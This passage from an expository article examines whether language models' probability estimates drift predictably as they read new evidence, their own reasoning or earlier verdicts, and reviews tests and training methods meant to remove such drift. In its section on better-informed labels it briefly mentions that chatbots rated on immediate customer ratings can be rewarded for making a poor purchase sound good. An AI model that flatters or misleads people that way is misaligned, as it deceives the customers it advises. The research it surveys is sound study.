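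*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) found several models that mostly made the opposite mistake. In one part of the test, the prompt listed the kinds of fact for which the record was complete. A fact missing from the record should have been called "false" if its kind was on the list and "unknown" if it wasn't. Mistral Medium 3.5 got all of the "unknown" cases right but only 57% of the "false" ones. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly everything correctly, so the instructions were probably clear enough.

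These habits can make estimates drift either up or down. A model that treats silence as a "no" starts too low if the missing document might be a permission, and too high if it might be a prohibition. A model that is slow to draw conclusions from silence goes wrong at the end instead. In the earlier example, a ten-part file has a 10% chance of containing a clause against early payment. If the model stays at 0.90 after reading all ten parts and finding nothing, and drops to 0 when it finds the clause, its final estimate averages 0.81. This is a predictable average fall of 0.09, even though the opening estimate of 0.90 was correct.

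### Documents missing for a reason, or arriving in another order

Yi and colleagues note that patients receive only the examinations that seem necessary. A missing result is therefore evidence about the patient, and a model that ignores gaps loses that evidence. Developers who create partial cases by deleting documents at random train their model to ignore gaps.

Suppose they do this for the early payment, so that the model outputs 0.60 for a file without the document. In the office that uses the model, favourable documents are in the file on the first day with probability 0.9, but staff are slower to pass on bad news, and the probability for unfavourable ones is only 0.4. The file then lacks a favourable document 6% of the time and an unfavourable one 24% of the time. Given a gap, the document is unfavourable with probability 0.8, and the estimate should be

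0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40.

The model's output of 0.60 will fall by 0.20 on average when the document arrives. If the developers had trained it on this office's own first-day files, it would have learned to output 0.40. But in an office where documents go missing at random, the estimate of a model trained this way would rise by 0.20 on average. The same model's estimates can therefore drift in one office but not in another.

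The order of the documents can matter in the same way. Suppose every training file held two documents, and clerks put a favourable one on top whenever there was one. An unfavourable document on top then meant that both were unfavourable, so the model learned to output 0.11 after seeing an unfavourable document first and 0.74 after seeing a favourable one. These outputs are correct for files in that order, but if the documents arrive in random order, the correct figures are 0.30 and 0.80. The model's estimate will then rise by 0.19 on average after an unfavourable first document and by 0.06 after a favourable one, though the estimate will be correct once the model has seen both documents.

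### Too little capacity or data

A model may train on the right partial cases and still be unable to represent the best estimates. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. The true answer is always "no" when some measurement is below −1 and always "yes" when it is above 1, and the chance of "yes" is exactly one half in between. No logistic curve has those two steps. The one with the lowest loss rises through the middle range, so its probabilities there are too low on the left and too high on the right. If such a model estimated a verdict from a first measurement just below 1, a sound later estimate would predictably be lower on average.

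The family of curves also contains a perfectly calibrated one, which outputs one half everywhere, but its loss is higher. So when a model is too simple, minimizing a proper loss can make it less calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues think large neural networks often avoid this because a few extra layers could remap the outputs in a simple way, so training has probably already found most of the reduction in loss that such remapping could give.

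This reasoning applies only if low loss on the training cases means low loss on new ones. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated because it had memorized small datasets. Partial cases make the shortage of data worse, because a file of ten documents has 1,023 incomplete versions, counting the empty one, and only one complete version. A model that has memorized its training files may recognize a case from the first page and output the verdict it learned. On new cases its early estimates will then be too extreme, so the high ones will tend to fall and the low ones to rise, though the average estimate over all cases may hardly move.

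### Position and the model's own words

A model may give a document more or less weight depending on its position in the input. Suppose a model gives the most recent document twice its proper effect on the log-odds, then corrects this when the next one arrives. After one document on the early payment, it outputs 0.91 or 0.11 instead of 0.80 or 0.30. Its outputs average 0.60 at the start, 0.59 after one document and 0.59 after two, so the averages show almost no drift. But an output of 0.91 will fall to 0.75 on average when the second document arrives, and an output of 0.11 will rise to 0.36.

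The model's own earlier words can also move its estimate. Suppose its estimate is 0.60, it writes "the judge would probably approve", and its estimate rises to 0.70 once that sentence is in its input. The sentence follows from the file the model has already read, so it contains no new evidence about the verdict. If the model writes such a sentence whenever its estimate is above one half, the rise of 0.10 is predictable. If it instead writes "approve" or "disapprove" at random, its movements may average zero and still be as uninformative as those of the agent who took a pill.

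Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reported drift of this general kind in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, in experiments where models continued a dataset with values they had generated themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported it in *From Drift to Coherence*, when a model answered the same question repeatedly. One plausible cause is that language models learn from what people write, and people tend to stick to an opinion once they have written it down.

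### What next-token training guarantees

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its predictions are scored with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so a model with the lowest possible loss would give each token a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text in the training data. If 60% of the documents that begin in a certain way end with the word "approved", that model's predictions imply a 0.60 chance of that ending. This probability is a martingale as more of the document appears, provided that documents continue as they do in the training data.

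Real models only approach the minimum loss, but they may come close enough for simple kinds of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that gives 70% of its probability to answers meaning "Paris" on a type of question where those answers are right only 60% of the time. Training could reduce the loss by making all those answers a little less likely, whatever their wording. To learn this adjustment, the model needs some internal indication, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected models to be calibrated if they had only learned to predict text and answered immediately. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. In more than 650 tests across many models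 and datasets, nearly all the models they expected to be calibrated were calibrated.

Calibration often failed after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Much of this training rewards good answers without using a proper scoring rule. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that gives approval a 60% chance scores best by always answering "approve", and its answers no longer show the 60% estimate. Step-by-step reasoning also disturbed calibration on mathematics problems, where a model usually can't predict its final answer before working it out. Text predictors that reasoned first were underconfident. On simpler problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

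Even perfect calibration of this kind concerns how texts continue, and an agent's case may differ from the training text in both its contents and the verdict being estimated. The model may have trained on little that resembles a client's file followed by pages of the agent's own notes. A document that ends with "approved" records what some clerk decided, which may not be what an ideal judge would say.

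The guarantee is weaker still for a probability that the model states in words. To a next-token predictor, "90%" is text like any other. The loss depends on how often writers put "90%" at that point, not on whether 90% of such payments deserve approval. Suppose 60% do, but 80% of the writers who give a figure write "90%" and the rest write "60%". A model with the lowest possible loss will produce the two figures in the same proportions, so its stated estimates will average 84%. If writers also tend to moderate their figures as they read further into a file, the model's stated estimates will drift downwards with theirs.

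## What drift has been measured in trained models?

Researchers have found predictable shifts in the estimates of many language models, but mostly after the models read their own output or an earlier conversation. They have done much less work on models that receive new evidence about a case, as an agent does when it reads a client's file. None of the experiments asked a model to estimate an ideal judge's verdict. The experiments that found shifts tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer at the frontier.

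### Regressing the revision on the earlier estimate

Suppose an investigator has many cases in which a model gave an estimate, received more text and gave another estimate. The investigator can fit a straight line to the revisions:

revision = a + b × earlier estimate + error.

If the estimates have the martingale property, the average revision is zero whatever the earlier estimate was, so a and b are both zero. If b is 0.1, an estimate of 0.80 rises by 0.03 more, on average, than an estimate of 0.50. Estimates tend to spread apart when the slope is positive and to move closer together when it is negative.

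The slope doesn't detect a shift that is the same in every case. If a model always starts 0.10 too low and ends up right, b is zero and a is 0.10, so the investigator should report the average revision as well. Neither figure shows which of the two estimates was wrong.

Noise in the measured estimates can produce a slope by itself. Suppose the true estimates vary across cases with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the error makes the first figure too high, it makes the measured revision too low by the same amount. The covariance between them is therefore −0.1² = −0.01, even if the true estimates don't drift. The measured first estimates have a variance of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, so the slope is

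−0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2.

Noise can also make a real effect appear reversed. If the true slope were +0.1, the covariance would be 0.1 × 0.04 − 0.01 = −0.006 and the measured slope would be −0.12. The investigator would conclude that the estimates were converging when they were spreading apart. To avoid this, the investigator can measure the first estimate twice and use one measurement to calculate the revision and the other to predict it, so that the same error doesn't enter both.

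In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) use a similar regression for a different kind of drift. They measure how far a model's word predictions diverge from GPT-4.1's over a conversation, and regress each change in this divergence on its current level. They interpret a negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium. But the slope would also be negative (−1) if the divergence varied at random around a fixed level, with no link between one turn and the next, because an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one.

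### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test that compares the expected squared movement of an estimate p with the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by the variance p(1 − p). The two are equal whenever the expected later estimate equals the present one. In the early payment example, both are 0.06. An agent who changes its estimate a lot without becoming much more certain is probably responding to something other than evidence.

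For a single revision, a little algebra gives

expected squared movement − expected fall in uncertainty = (1 − 2p) × expected revision.

The right side is zero when p is 0.50, so the test can't detect drift from that starting point. If revisions average zero over a large set of cases, the average excess movement is −2b times the variance of the earlier estimates, where b is the regression slope. The two tests then give the same information about a single revision, and a positive slope appears as too little movement.

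The movement test is more useful for a whole sequence of estimates than for a single step. The earlier agent that overreacts to the document goes to 0.90 or 0.15 instead of 0.80 or 0.30. Its expected later estimate is still 0.60, so its expected squared movement and its expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.135 at this step. If the agent then learns the verdict, its estimate goes to 1 or 0. Over both steps, the total squared movement averages 0.33 but the uncertainty falls by only 0.24, and the excess of 0.09 shows that the agent overreacted.

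Noise also affects this test. If two successive measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured squared movement between them exceeds the true value by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 on average, which is a third of the true movement in the payment example. The average fall in uncertainty doesn't change, because the noise lowers both uncertainties by the same amount.

### Models that read their own predictions

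When a model predicts the next item in a dataset, an experimenter can draw an item from its predictions, add it to the input and have the model predict again. Averaging the new predictions over many draws estimates the later prediction expected under the model's own probabilities. Comparing that average with the first prediction tests the equality on its subjective reading. Testing the objective reading would require real new data.

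Falck and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of a company testing a headache drug on 100 patients. The company has results for 50 and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model should give patient 51 and patient 100 the same average chance of recovery. If the average is higher for patient 100, the model's estimate has risen because of results that the model itself generated.

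In their main experiment, they gave models 50 simulated coin flips, with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had the models continue the sequence many times. They checked whether the average result stayed the same at later positions and whether one generated flip predicted the change between two later flips. They compared both measurements with the range expected from a simple Bayesian model. Over 25 generated flips, the models mostly stayed within this range, although GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 flips, more of the models fell outside it.

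The models did worse with data other than coin flips. When Falck and colleagues used numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1, every model they reported except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with short written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In another test, as the number of observed flips grew, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than a Bayesian model's would.

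Long sequences are a demanding test because they give a model more chances to lose track of the task. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each flip will do so at least once in 22% of 25-flip sequences and 63% of 100-flip sequences. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers. They tested models from 2024 or earlier on artificial data, but their results show that coherent short-run predictions on one kind of data don't guarantee coherent predictions on another.

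Kim and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to keep answering the same multiple-choice question, one letter per line. They read each option's probability directly from the model, which avoided the noise of estimating it from sampled answers. For Llama on a commonsense question, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although the model had received no new evidence about the question, only its own earlier answers.

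A model of this kind is always consistent about any one answer in the list. Its initial probability that the tenth answer will be "A" always equals the average of its later probabilities for that same answer, because it draws the intermediate answers from its own probabilities. The shift arises because the first and tenth answers have different probabilities of being "A". It counts as drift in the model's opinion only if both answers are meant to express the same opinion about the question. That seems a fair reading of the instructions, but it is an extra assumption.

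The settled opinion was also less accurate. On the commonsense questions, Llama chose the correct option 78% of the time when Kim and colleagues asked it once, but only 50% of the time when they took its opinion from a long list of answers. Its accuracy fell from 61% to 46% on a broad knowledge test, and from 81% to 63% on school science questions. The unusual instruction to list answers may explain part of the drop, but an estimate that has stopped drifting may still be worse than the one the model started with.

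### Models that read their own reasoning

*Martingale Score* applies the regression to written reasoning. It covers six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, and value-laden claims from a debating forum. Each model received all the information for a question at the start, so any later change in its estimates came from its own reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type.

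| Questions | Average slope per reasoning step | Rise at 0.80 minus rise at 0.50, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Accepting papers | 0.086 | 0.026 |
| Value-laden claims | 0.103 | 0.031 |

These changes are small for one step but can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. For every model and prompt, the slope was higher on the value-laden claims than on the forecasts. The value-laden claims resemble an ideal judge's verdict more than the other questions do, but they have no known answers, so nobody can check whether the early or the late estimates were better.

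For the forecasts, combinations with slopes further from zero also had larger average squared errors. At a slope of about 0.04, the forecasts were slightly worse than always answering 0.50. This suggests the later estimates were overconfident, not just that the early ones were too cautious. *Martingale Score* found no reliable link of this kind for the conference papers.

However, the estimates came from GPT-4o, not from the models that did the reasoning. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and gave its own probability after every step. The slopes therefore measure how GPT-4o's estimates change as it reads another model's argument. If the argument is one-sided, GPT-4o is like a reader who hears only from an advocate. It may be making the naive reader's mistake, even if the model that wrote the argument would have given the same probability throughout.

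GPT-4o also received the whole chain at once, with instructions to base each estimate only on the steps up to that point. If it failed to ignore the later steps, its early estimates would already include part of the later revision. Suppose the true estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the revisions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the first estimate already includes a fifth of each revision. The covariance between the first estimate and the remaining revision is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0016. This gives a slope of about 0.04 without any drift, which is close to the average slope for the forecasts.

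The paper's checks wouldn't reveal whether this leak happened. Other language models' estimates had correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78 with GPT-4o's. Two people who did the same task on about 20 questions each had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. But these judges worked in the same way, so they might all have made the same mistake. Independent noise in the estimates can't explain the results, because it would lower the slopes. To rule out a leak, an investigator could show the judge one more step at a time and collect each estimate before revealing the next step.

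The effects of different prompts are also hard to interpret, because the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The average slope was 0.075 without a special prompt, 0.072 when the prompt asked for critical thinking, and 0.082 when it told the model to argue only for its existing belief. The three negative slopes all occurred when models argued only for their existing belief about a paper, where one would expect entrenchment to be strongest.

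*Martingale Score* also had two copies of each model debate opposite sides of a question, but this didn't reliably remove the drift. On the forecasts, none of the 18 slopes was distinguishable from zero, as one would expect if one-sided arguments had caused the earlier slopes. But on the conference papers, all 18 slopes were positive, 11 of them significantly, and the largest was 0.25.

### Persuasion and long reading

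Other experiments measured a model's opinion before and after a long interaction. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models that disagreed about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a risky request. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its choice between two opposing statements 54.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9%. When the other model instead tried to persuade them with factual information, GPT-5 changed its choice 72.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 27.2%.

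A changed choice may reflect a large shift in opinion or a slip from 0.51 to 0.49, so Geng and colleagues also asked the models to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. GPT-5 moved an average of 27 to 36 points away from its initial position, depending on the method of persuasion, and Claude Sonnet 4 moved 14 to 20. Noise could account for some of this, because a first rating that is extreme by chance will usually move back towards the middle. If true ratings had a spread of 20 points around an average of 50, and noise added 10 points of spread, a first rating of 80 would fall by about 6 points, much less than GPT-5's shifts.

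Anyone who knew the model's initial rating and the experiment's design could have predicted the direction of the shift, because the persuader always argued against the model's initial position. That doesn't prove the model made a mistake, since it may not have expected a challenge before the conversation, and another model's disagreement can be good evidence. But if a persuader will object whatever the merits of the case, only the quality of its arguments should count. A model that knew the persuader would always object and still moved by 30 points on average would be making a predictable error.

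Geng and colleagues also had models read up to 80,000 words of text by or about political and historical figures, and asked them 51 political survey questions before and after. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models did their own web research on these subjects, Grok 4 changed 10.8% and GPT-5 changed 1.7%. Some change could be reasonable, because the texts contained arguments about politics. But they included well-known books such as *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*, and a model that had already learned these arguments in training would gain little new evidence by reading them again.

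The study reports how often opinions changed, but this doesn't by itself show drift, because a perfectly rational reader's opinions would change too. A test for drift would compare the model's probabilities before reading with its probabilities after reading, averaged over all the texts it might have received. A shift to the right after conservative texts and an equal shift to the left after progressive ones could cancel out. These shifts would violate the equality only if the model already knew which kind of text it was about to read and what that text would say.

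### Earlier verdicts on other cases

An agent that judges many payments in one conversation has its earlier verdicts in its input when it judges the next payment. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged every item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 verdicts on other items. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split.

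In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common answer differed from its answer in a fresh conversation. The rate was 29% for code and 6% for meals. Each comparison used ten answers per condition, so some of these changes would happen by chance, but answers in fresh conversations were usually consistent. Shifts were about twice as large for items the model had been uncertain about. For most of the experiment, five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as fifty.

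The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit defines the score as the change in the frequency of "no" after mostly negative or evenly split histories, and of "yes" after mostly positive ones.

| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Meaning under the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "No" becomes less frequent |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" becomes more frequent |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "No" becomes less frequent |

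By this definition, all three histories made the models more favourable. But Temkit interprets the negative scores as a shift towards "no". The first-word probabilities from two of the models fit the definition better than they fit that interpretation. In fresh conversations about code, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.13 and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 0.14. Both gave it a higher probability after mostly negative histories as well as after mostly positive ones. The evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones is therefore stronger than the evidence for the paper's account of how they do so.

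Earlier verdicts can be relevant to a new one. If an experienced reviewer has rejected nine programs out of ten, a newcomer can learn that the standard is high. Temkit therefore also replaced the verdicts with general knowledge, such as the capital of France. Llama's score for "no" on code then changed by 0.18, compared with 0.45 after evenly split verdicts. GPT-4.1 Nano's score changed by 0.05, which was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.30 after evenly split verdicts. Llama's result is the clearest case of drift in this group, because facts about France are irrelevant to whether a program works.

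### Cases that arrive in stages

A test of the original question should give an agent new evidence about the same verdict over time, as happens when an agent reads a file one document at a time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the closest design. It applies both the regression test and the movement test to agents that make decisions as new observations arrive. The tests use the agents' probabilities for the values of one feature of the search, which either come from a language-model judge or are inferred from the agent's own actions. Both sources are noisy, so the paper corrects both tests for measurement error.

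The tests still work if an agent chooses what to observe next, as long as it bases the choice only on what it already knows. But they measure the agent's beliefs only as well as the judge or the agent's actions reveal them. For example, an agent might try an unlikely option because it would learn a lot from the result, and an investigator who inferred its beliefs from this choice would overestimate its confidence in that option.

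Medical diagnosis also suits this kind of measurement, because symptoms and test results arrive over time and doctors often establish the correct diagnosis later. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a model divides its probability among 8 to 12 possible diagnoses and a category for anything else. The list stays the same as the evidence changes, so each probability remains an estimate of the same quantity. The probabilities must sum to within 0.01 of 1, and answers that fail this check are not simply rescaled.

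In one test, the model receives either a fact that ranked highly with hindsight or a control fact. If an experimenter chooses a fact because it helps identify the correct diagnosis, even a perfect reasoner's probability for that diagnosis should rise on average. A test for drift would have to include unhelpful and misleading facts as often as a real doctor would meet them, and track every diagnosis, not just the correct one.

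*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gives a model ten candidate diagnoses and reveals one piece of evidence per turn. The model can then diagnose the patient or wait for more evidence. At each turn, the experimenters also calculate the probability the model assigns to each candidate after a fixed opening for the answer, so the model doesn't have to state a percentage. They could test the resulting sequence of probabilities for drift.

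In the ordinary version of the task, a case ends when the model makes a diagnosis. The remaining cases are the ones the model found harder, so comparing averages from turn to turn can be misleading. Suppose an agent stops working on the early payment as soon as its estimate reaches 0.80. After one document, 60% of cases have ended at 0.80 and the rest stand at 0.30. The average over open cases has fallen from 0.60 to 0.30. But the average should include the last estimate from each finished case, and it then stays at 0.60, so there is no drift.

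Other medical tests measure related abilities without measuring drift:

- *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) reveals psychiatric cases section by section and records whether a model diagnoses, asks for more information or declines to decide. It compares the model's choice with the point at which psychiatrists thought there was enough information. A model might have good probabilities and still diagnose too early because it gives too little weight to the cost of a mistake.
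- *CUPCase* (2025) gives GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B the first 20% of a case report, then the first 40%, and so on, and measures how often they find the correct diagnosis. The results concern accuracy, which should normally improve with more information. The authors of published case reports usually know the diagnosis when they write, so the early details may also be more helpful than those a doctor would first hear.

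*MedClarify* (2026) describes a possible cause of drift in such cases. A model that produces new confidence scores from the updated description at every turn may keep relying on the same few prominent details and fail to use what it inferred earlier. The paper's system instead uses Bayes' rule to combine new evidence with its previous probabilities. It then smooths the result to prevent extreme probabilities, but smoothing can also cause drift. For example, taking the square root of the odds would change the payment estimates of 0.80 and 0.30 to about 0.67 and 0.40. Their weighted average would be 0.56, a foreseeable fall of 0.04 from the initial 0.60.

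### Scores for unfinished answers

An unfinished answer is also a partial case. Developers use process reward models to score each step of a solution, often so that a system can abandon unpromising attempts. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. If the model that writes the solution stays the same, the true probability is a martingale as steps are added.

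*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading process reward models often overestimate the probability that an unfinished solution will turn out to be correct. This is the most direct evidence of a bias in estimates from partial cases. If a model gives unfinished solutions an average score of 0.70 and only half of them turn out to be correct, the scores will fall by 0.20 on average once somebody checks the answers. Developers may not notice this if they only use the scores to rank solutions, because lowering every score by the same proportion wouldn't change the ranking. The bias matters when a system uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make.

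The correct score also depends on which model will finish the solution. A strong model might complete a half-written proof 80% of the time and a weaker one only 40%. A reward model that learned from the strong model's attempts would overestimate the weaker model's chances, even if it predicted the strong model's success rate perfectly.

Estimates of the true probability are noisy because developers make them by having a model finish the same partial solution several times. With eight attempts and a true probability of 0.50, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.18. If an investigator used such estimates as the earlier figures in the regression, the noise alone could produce a substantial negative slope.

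Other reward models score the quality of a response instead. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared partial and final scores on 50 prompts, using responses from Llama-3.1-8B and a reward model based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. The paper concludes that partial scores strongly predict final ones.

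A high correlation is compatible with a large drift. If every partial score were one point too low, the correlation would be the same, but every score would rise by a point. To be unbiased predictions of the final scores, the first-block scores would also need a standard deviation only 51% as large, given the correlation of 0.51. If the two standard deviations were equal, a response that scored one point above average after the first block would be expected to finish only 0.51 points above average, a predictable fall of about half a point relative to the average response.

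## Can a model be trained to give now the estimate it would reach later?

Developers can train a model to give its later estimate now if they have enough cases in which they know the later estimate or the final verdict. They can train the model on better-informed verdicts, train each of its estimates towards the next one, or pair it with a second model that looks for arguments that would change the estimate. Researchers have tried versions of all three methods on a small scale. Each is meant to make revisions harder to predict, but the estimates can still be wrong unless the training includes sound verdicts from outside the model.

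### Training on the better-informed verdict

In the most direct method, developers collect partial cases, have each one investigated thoroughly, label the partial version with the resulting verdict, and train the model with a proper scoring rule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the outputs would equal the expected verdict and wouldn't drift. The difficulty is the time needed to label the cases. If a proper investigation of one payment takes five hours, labelling 10,000 payments takes 50,000 hours, or nearly thirty working years.

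In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) proposed reducing the need for slow judgments by collecting many quick ones and only a few slow ones. The project's code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a headline about a city council voting to impeach its mayor. Most people can guess at once whether it is true, but would need to research it to be sure. The quick guess is easy to collect and gives some information about the slow judgment.

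Suppose reviewers approve 70% of payments at a glance but only 60% after an hour's work. A developer who used the quick judgments as labels would train the model to give initial estimates that are 0.10 too high on average. The developer would do better to collect both judgments on some cases and learn how they differ. If reviewers switch from approval to disapproval in 13% of cases and the other way in 3%, then 500 pairs of judgments, together with 10,000 quick judgments on other cases, would determine the slow approval rate about as precisely as 750 slow judgments. The gain would be larger if reviewers changed their minds less often, but the model would then have less to learn.

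Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. One task used Fermi questions, which call for rough mental arithmetic. People judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other task, people judged whether political claims were true and could search the web. On each Fermi question, people gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. For the political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

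The models had to predict an individual's slow judgment, whether or not it was correct. The table gives their mean squared errors when Evans and colleagues trained them on all the slow judgments outside the test set.

| Prediction | Political claims | Fermi questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Judgments of similar people | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| Regression on all judgments of the same question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
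| Average judgment, given the correct answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

The regression did best among the methods that didn't have the correct answers, although it ignored the question's wording and the person's identity. On the political claims, it was only slightly better than always predicting 50%. When Evans and colleagues hid all but about 3% of the slow judgments, its error rose only to 0.127 for the political claims and 0.114 for the Fermi questions. But the quick and slow judgments in this dataset were more alike than Evans and colleagues had hoped, so the small rise in error may not show that quick judgments can replace slow ones.

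They concluded that the data were a poor test for other reasons too. They couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise, because the typical person answered only five questions per task. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the models couldn't learn from the wording which questions were hard, and the language models they tried memorized the examples. They also hid the person's own quick judgment from the models for about 80% of the test items, so the errors mostly reflect how well the models could predict a person's slow judgment from other people's answers. In a third task, researchers rated how useful machine learning papers would be for their own work. Such a rating is closer to a verdict than an answer to a question about whales, but too few people volunteered.

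Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that reward longer thought, and later work has mostly used outcomes to get better-informed labels. In mathematics, for example, developers often have a model write many solutions, check each final answer, and label every partial solution by whether the finished one was correct. This is easy because a program can check the answers. *RLHS* (2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots that advise customers. Developers usually ask customers to rate the advice immediately, which can reward a chatbot for making a poor purchase sound good. *RLHS* instead simulates what happens after the customer decides and has the evaluator rate the advice after seeing that outcome. The rating is better informed only if the simulated outcome is realistic.

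Labels can also bias a model's estimates if they come from unrepresentative cases. Suppose the client investigates only disputed payments, which make up half of all payments, and the ideal judge would approve 40% of these and 80% of the rest. If the files don't show which payments will be disputed, a model trained on the investigated ones will initially estimate 0.40 for every payment, when the correct figure is 0.60.

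### Training each estimate towards the next

A case that arrives in stages produces a series of estimates, and each of these can serve as the training target for the one before it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, set out this method in 1988 under the name temporal-difference learning. Conventional training compares a prediction with the eventual outcome, but Sutton's method compares it with the next prediction:

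new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate),

where α is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Take the model that starts too low on the early payment. It gives 0.50 before the document arrives, and correctly gives 0.80 or 0.30 afterwards. Let α be 0.1. If the document in the first training file is favourable, the opening estimate becomes

0.50 + 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.53.

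If the document in the next file is unfavourable, it becomes

0.53 + 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.53) = 0.507.

Since 60% of the documents are favourable, the later estimates average 0.60, and each update moves the opening estimate, on average, a tenth of the way to 0.60. The updates have a predictable direction until the present estimate equals the expected later one.

Training on the verdicts themselves would also lead to 0.60, because the targets would be 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. But those targets have a variance of 0.24, while the later estimates of 0.80 and 0.30 have a variance of 0.06. If the later estimates are correct, a model trained on them therefore needs about a quarter as many files to learn its opening estimate equally precisely. If they are too high, however, training on them would push a correct opening estimate too high as well.

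For this reason, *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) uses the true label as the target for the last estimate and the next estimate as the target for each earlier one. Information from the labels therefore spreads backwards through the sequence. In practice, the method mixes the two kinds of target, with a weight of λ on the label and 1 − λ on the next estimate. For example, with λ at 0.5, if the document is favourable and the judge approves, the target for the opening estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training on the label, and setting it to 0 gives training on the next estimate alone.

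Each training update treats the later estimate as fixed. If training adjusted both estimates to bring them closer, the model could reduce its penalty by responding less to the document. It could remove the penalty entirely by giving 0.60 in every case.

Maystre and colleagues also work out how much data the method can save in a simplified case. Suppose files have 20 kinds of first page and 20 kinds of second page, any first page is equally likely to precede any second page, and the verdict is equally likely to go either way. To estimate the approval rate for one kind of first page directly, a model can use only the files that begin with that kind of page. If the model learns through the second page, it can use the verdicts from all the files. With enough data, its expected squared error is 20 times smaller than with direct estimation. The proof covers models that store a separate number for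 each kind of page, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks.

They then trained small language models to classify texts from their first few tokens. On a collection of medical texts, accuracy after four tokens was 30.5% with ordinary training and 33.7% with the new method. On newsgroup posts, it rose from 27.7% to 33.4%. Accuracy on complete texts changed by less than one percentage point, rising on three datasets and falling on one. On the medical texts, a model with ordinary training had to be about ten times larger to match one trained with the new method. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether frontier models would gain as much.

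In another experiment, a model estimated whether an unfinished solution to a school mathematics problem would reach the right answer. After eight tokens, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. Maystre and colleagues reached the same accuracy with 23% to 33% fewer tokens by starting twice as many solutions and finishing only the more promising half.

They also report that successive predictions became more alike. Their measure counts all movement, foreseeable or not, so this doesn't show that the drift fell. A better check would be to regress the revisions on the earlier estimates, as the studies of drift did.

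### A loss without correct answers

Kim and colleagues used the later estimate as a target in a setting where no new evidence arrives. They had found that a model's answers to one question shift as it writes a list of them, and they tried to remove the shift through training. Their self-consistency loss works as follows:

- The model writes several lists of answers to the same question.
- The method averages the model's probabilities for each option at an early place in the list, and again at a later place, within the first six answers.
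- Training adjusts the model so that the early probabilities match the later ones, which stay fixed during the update.

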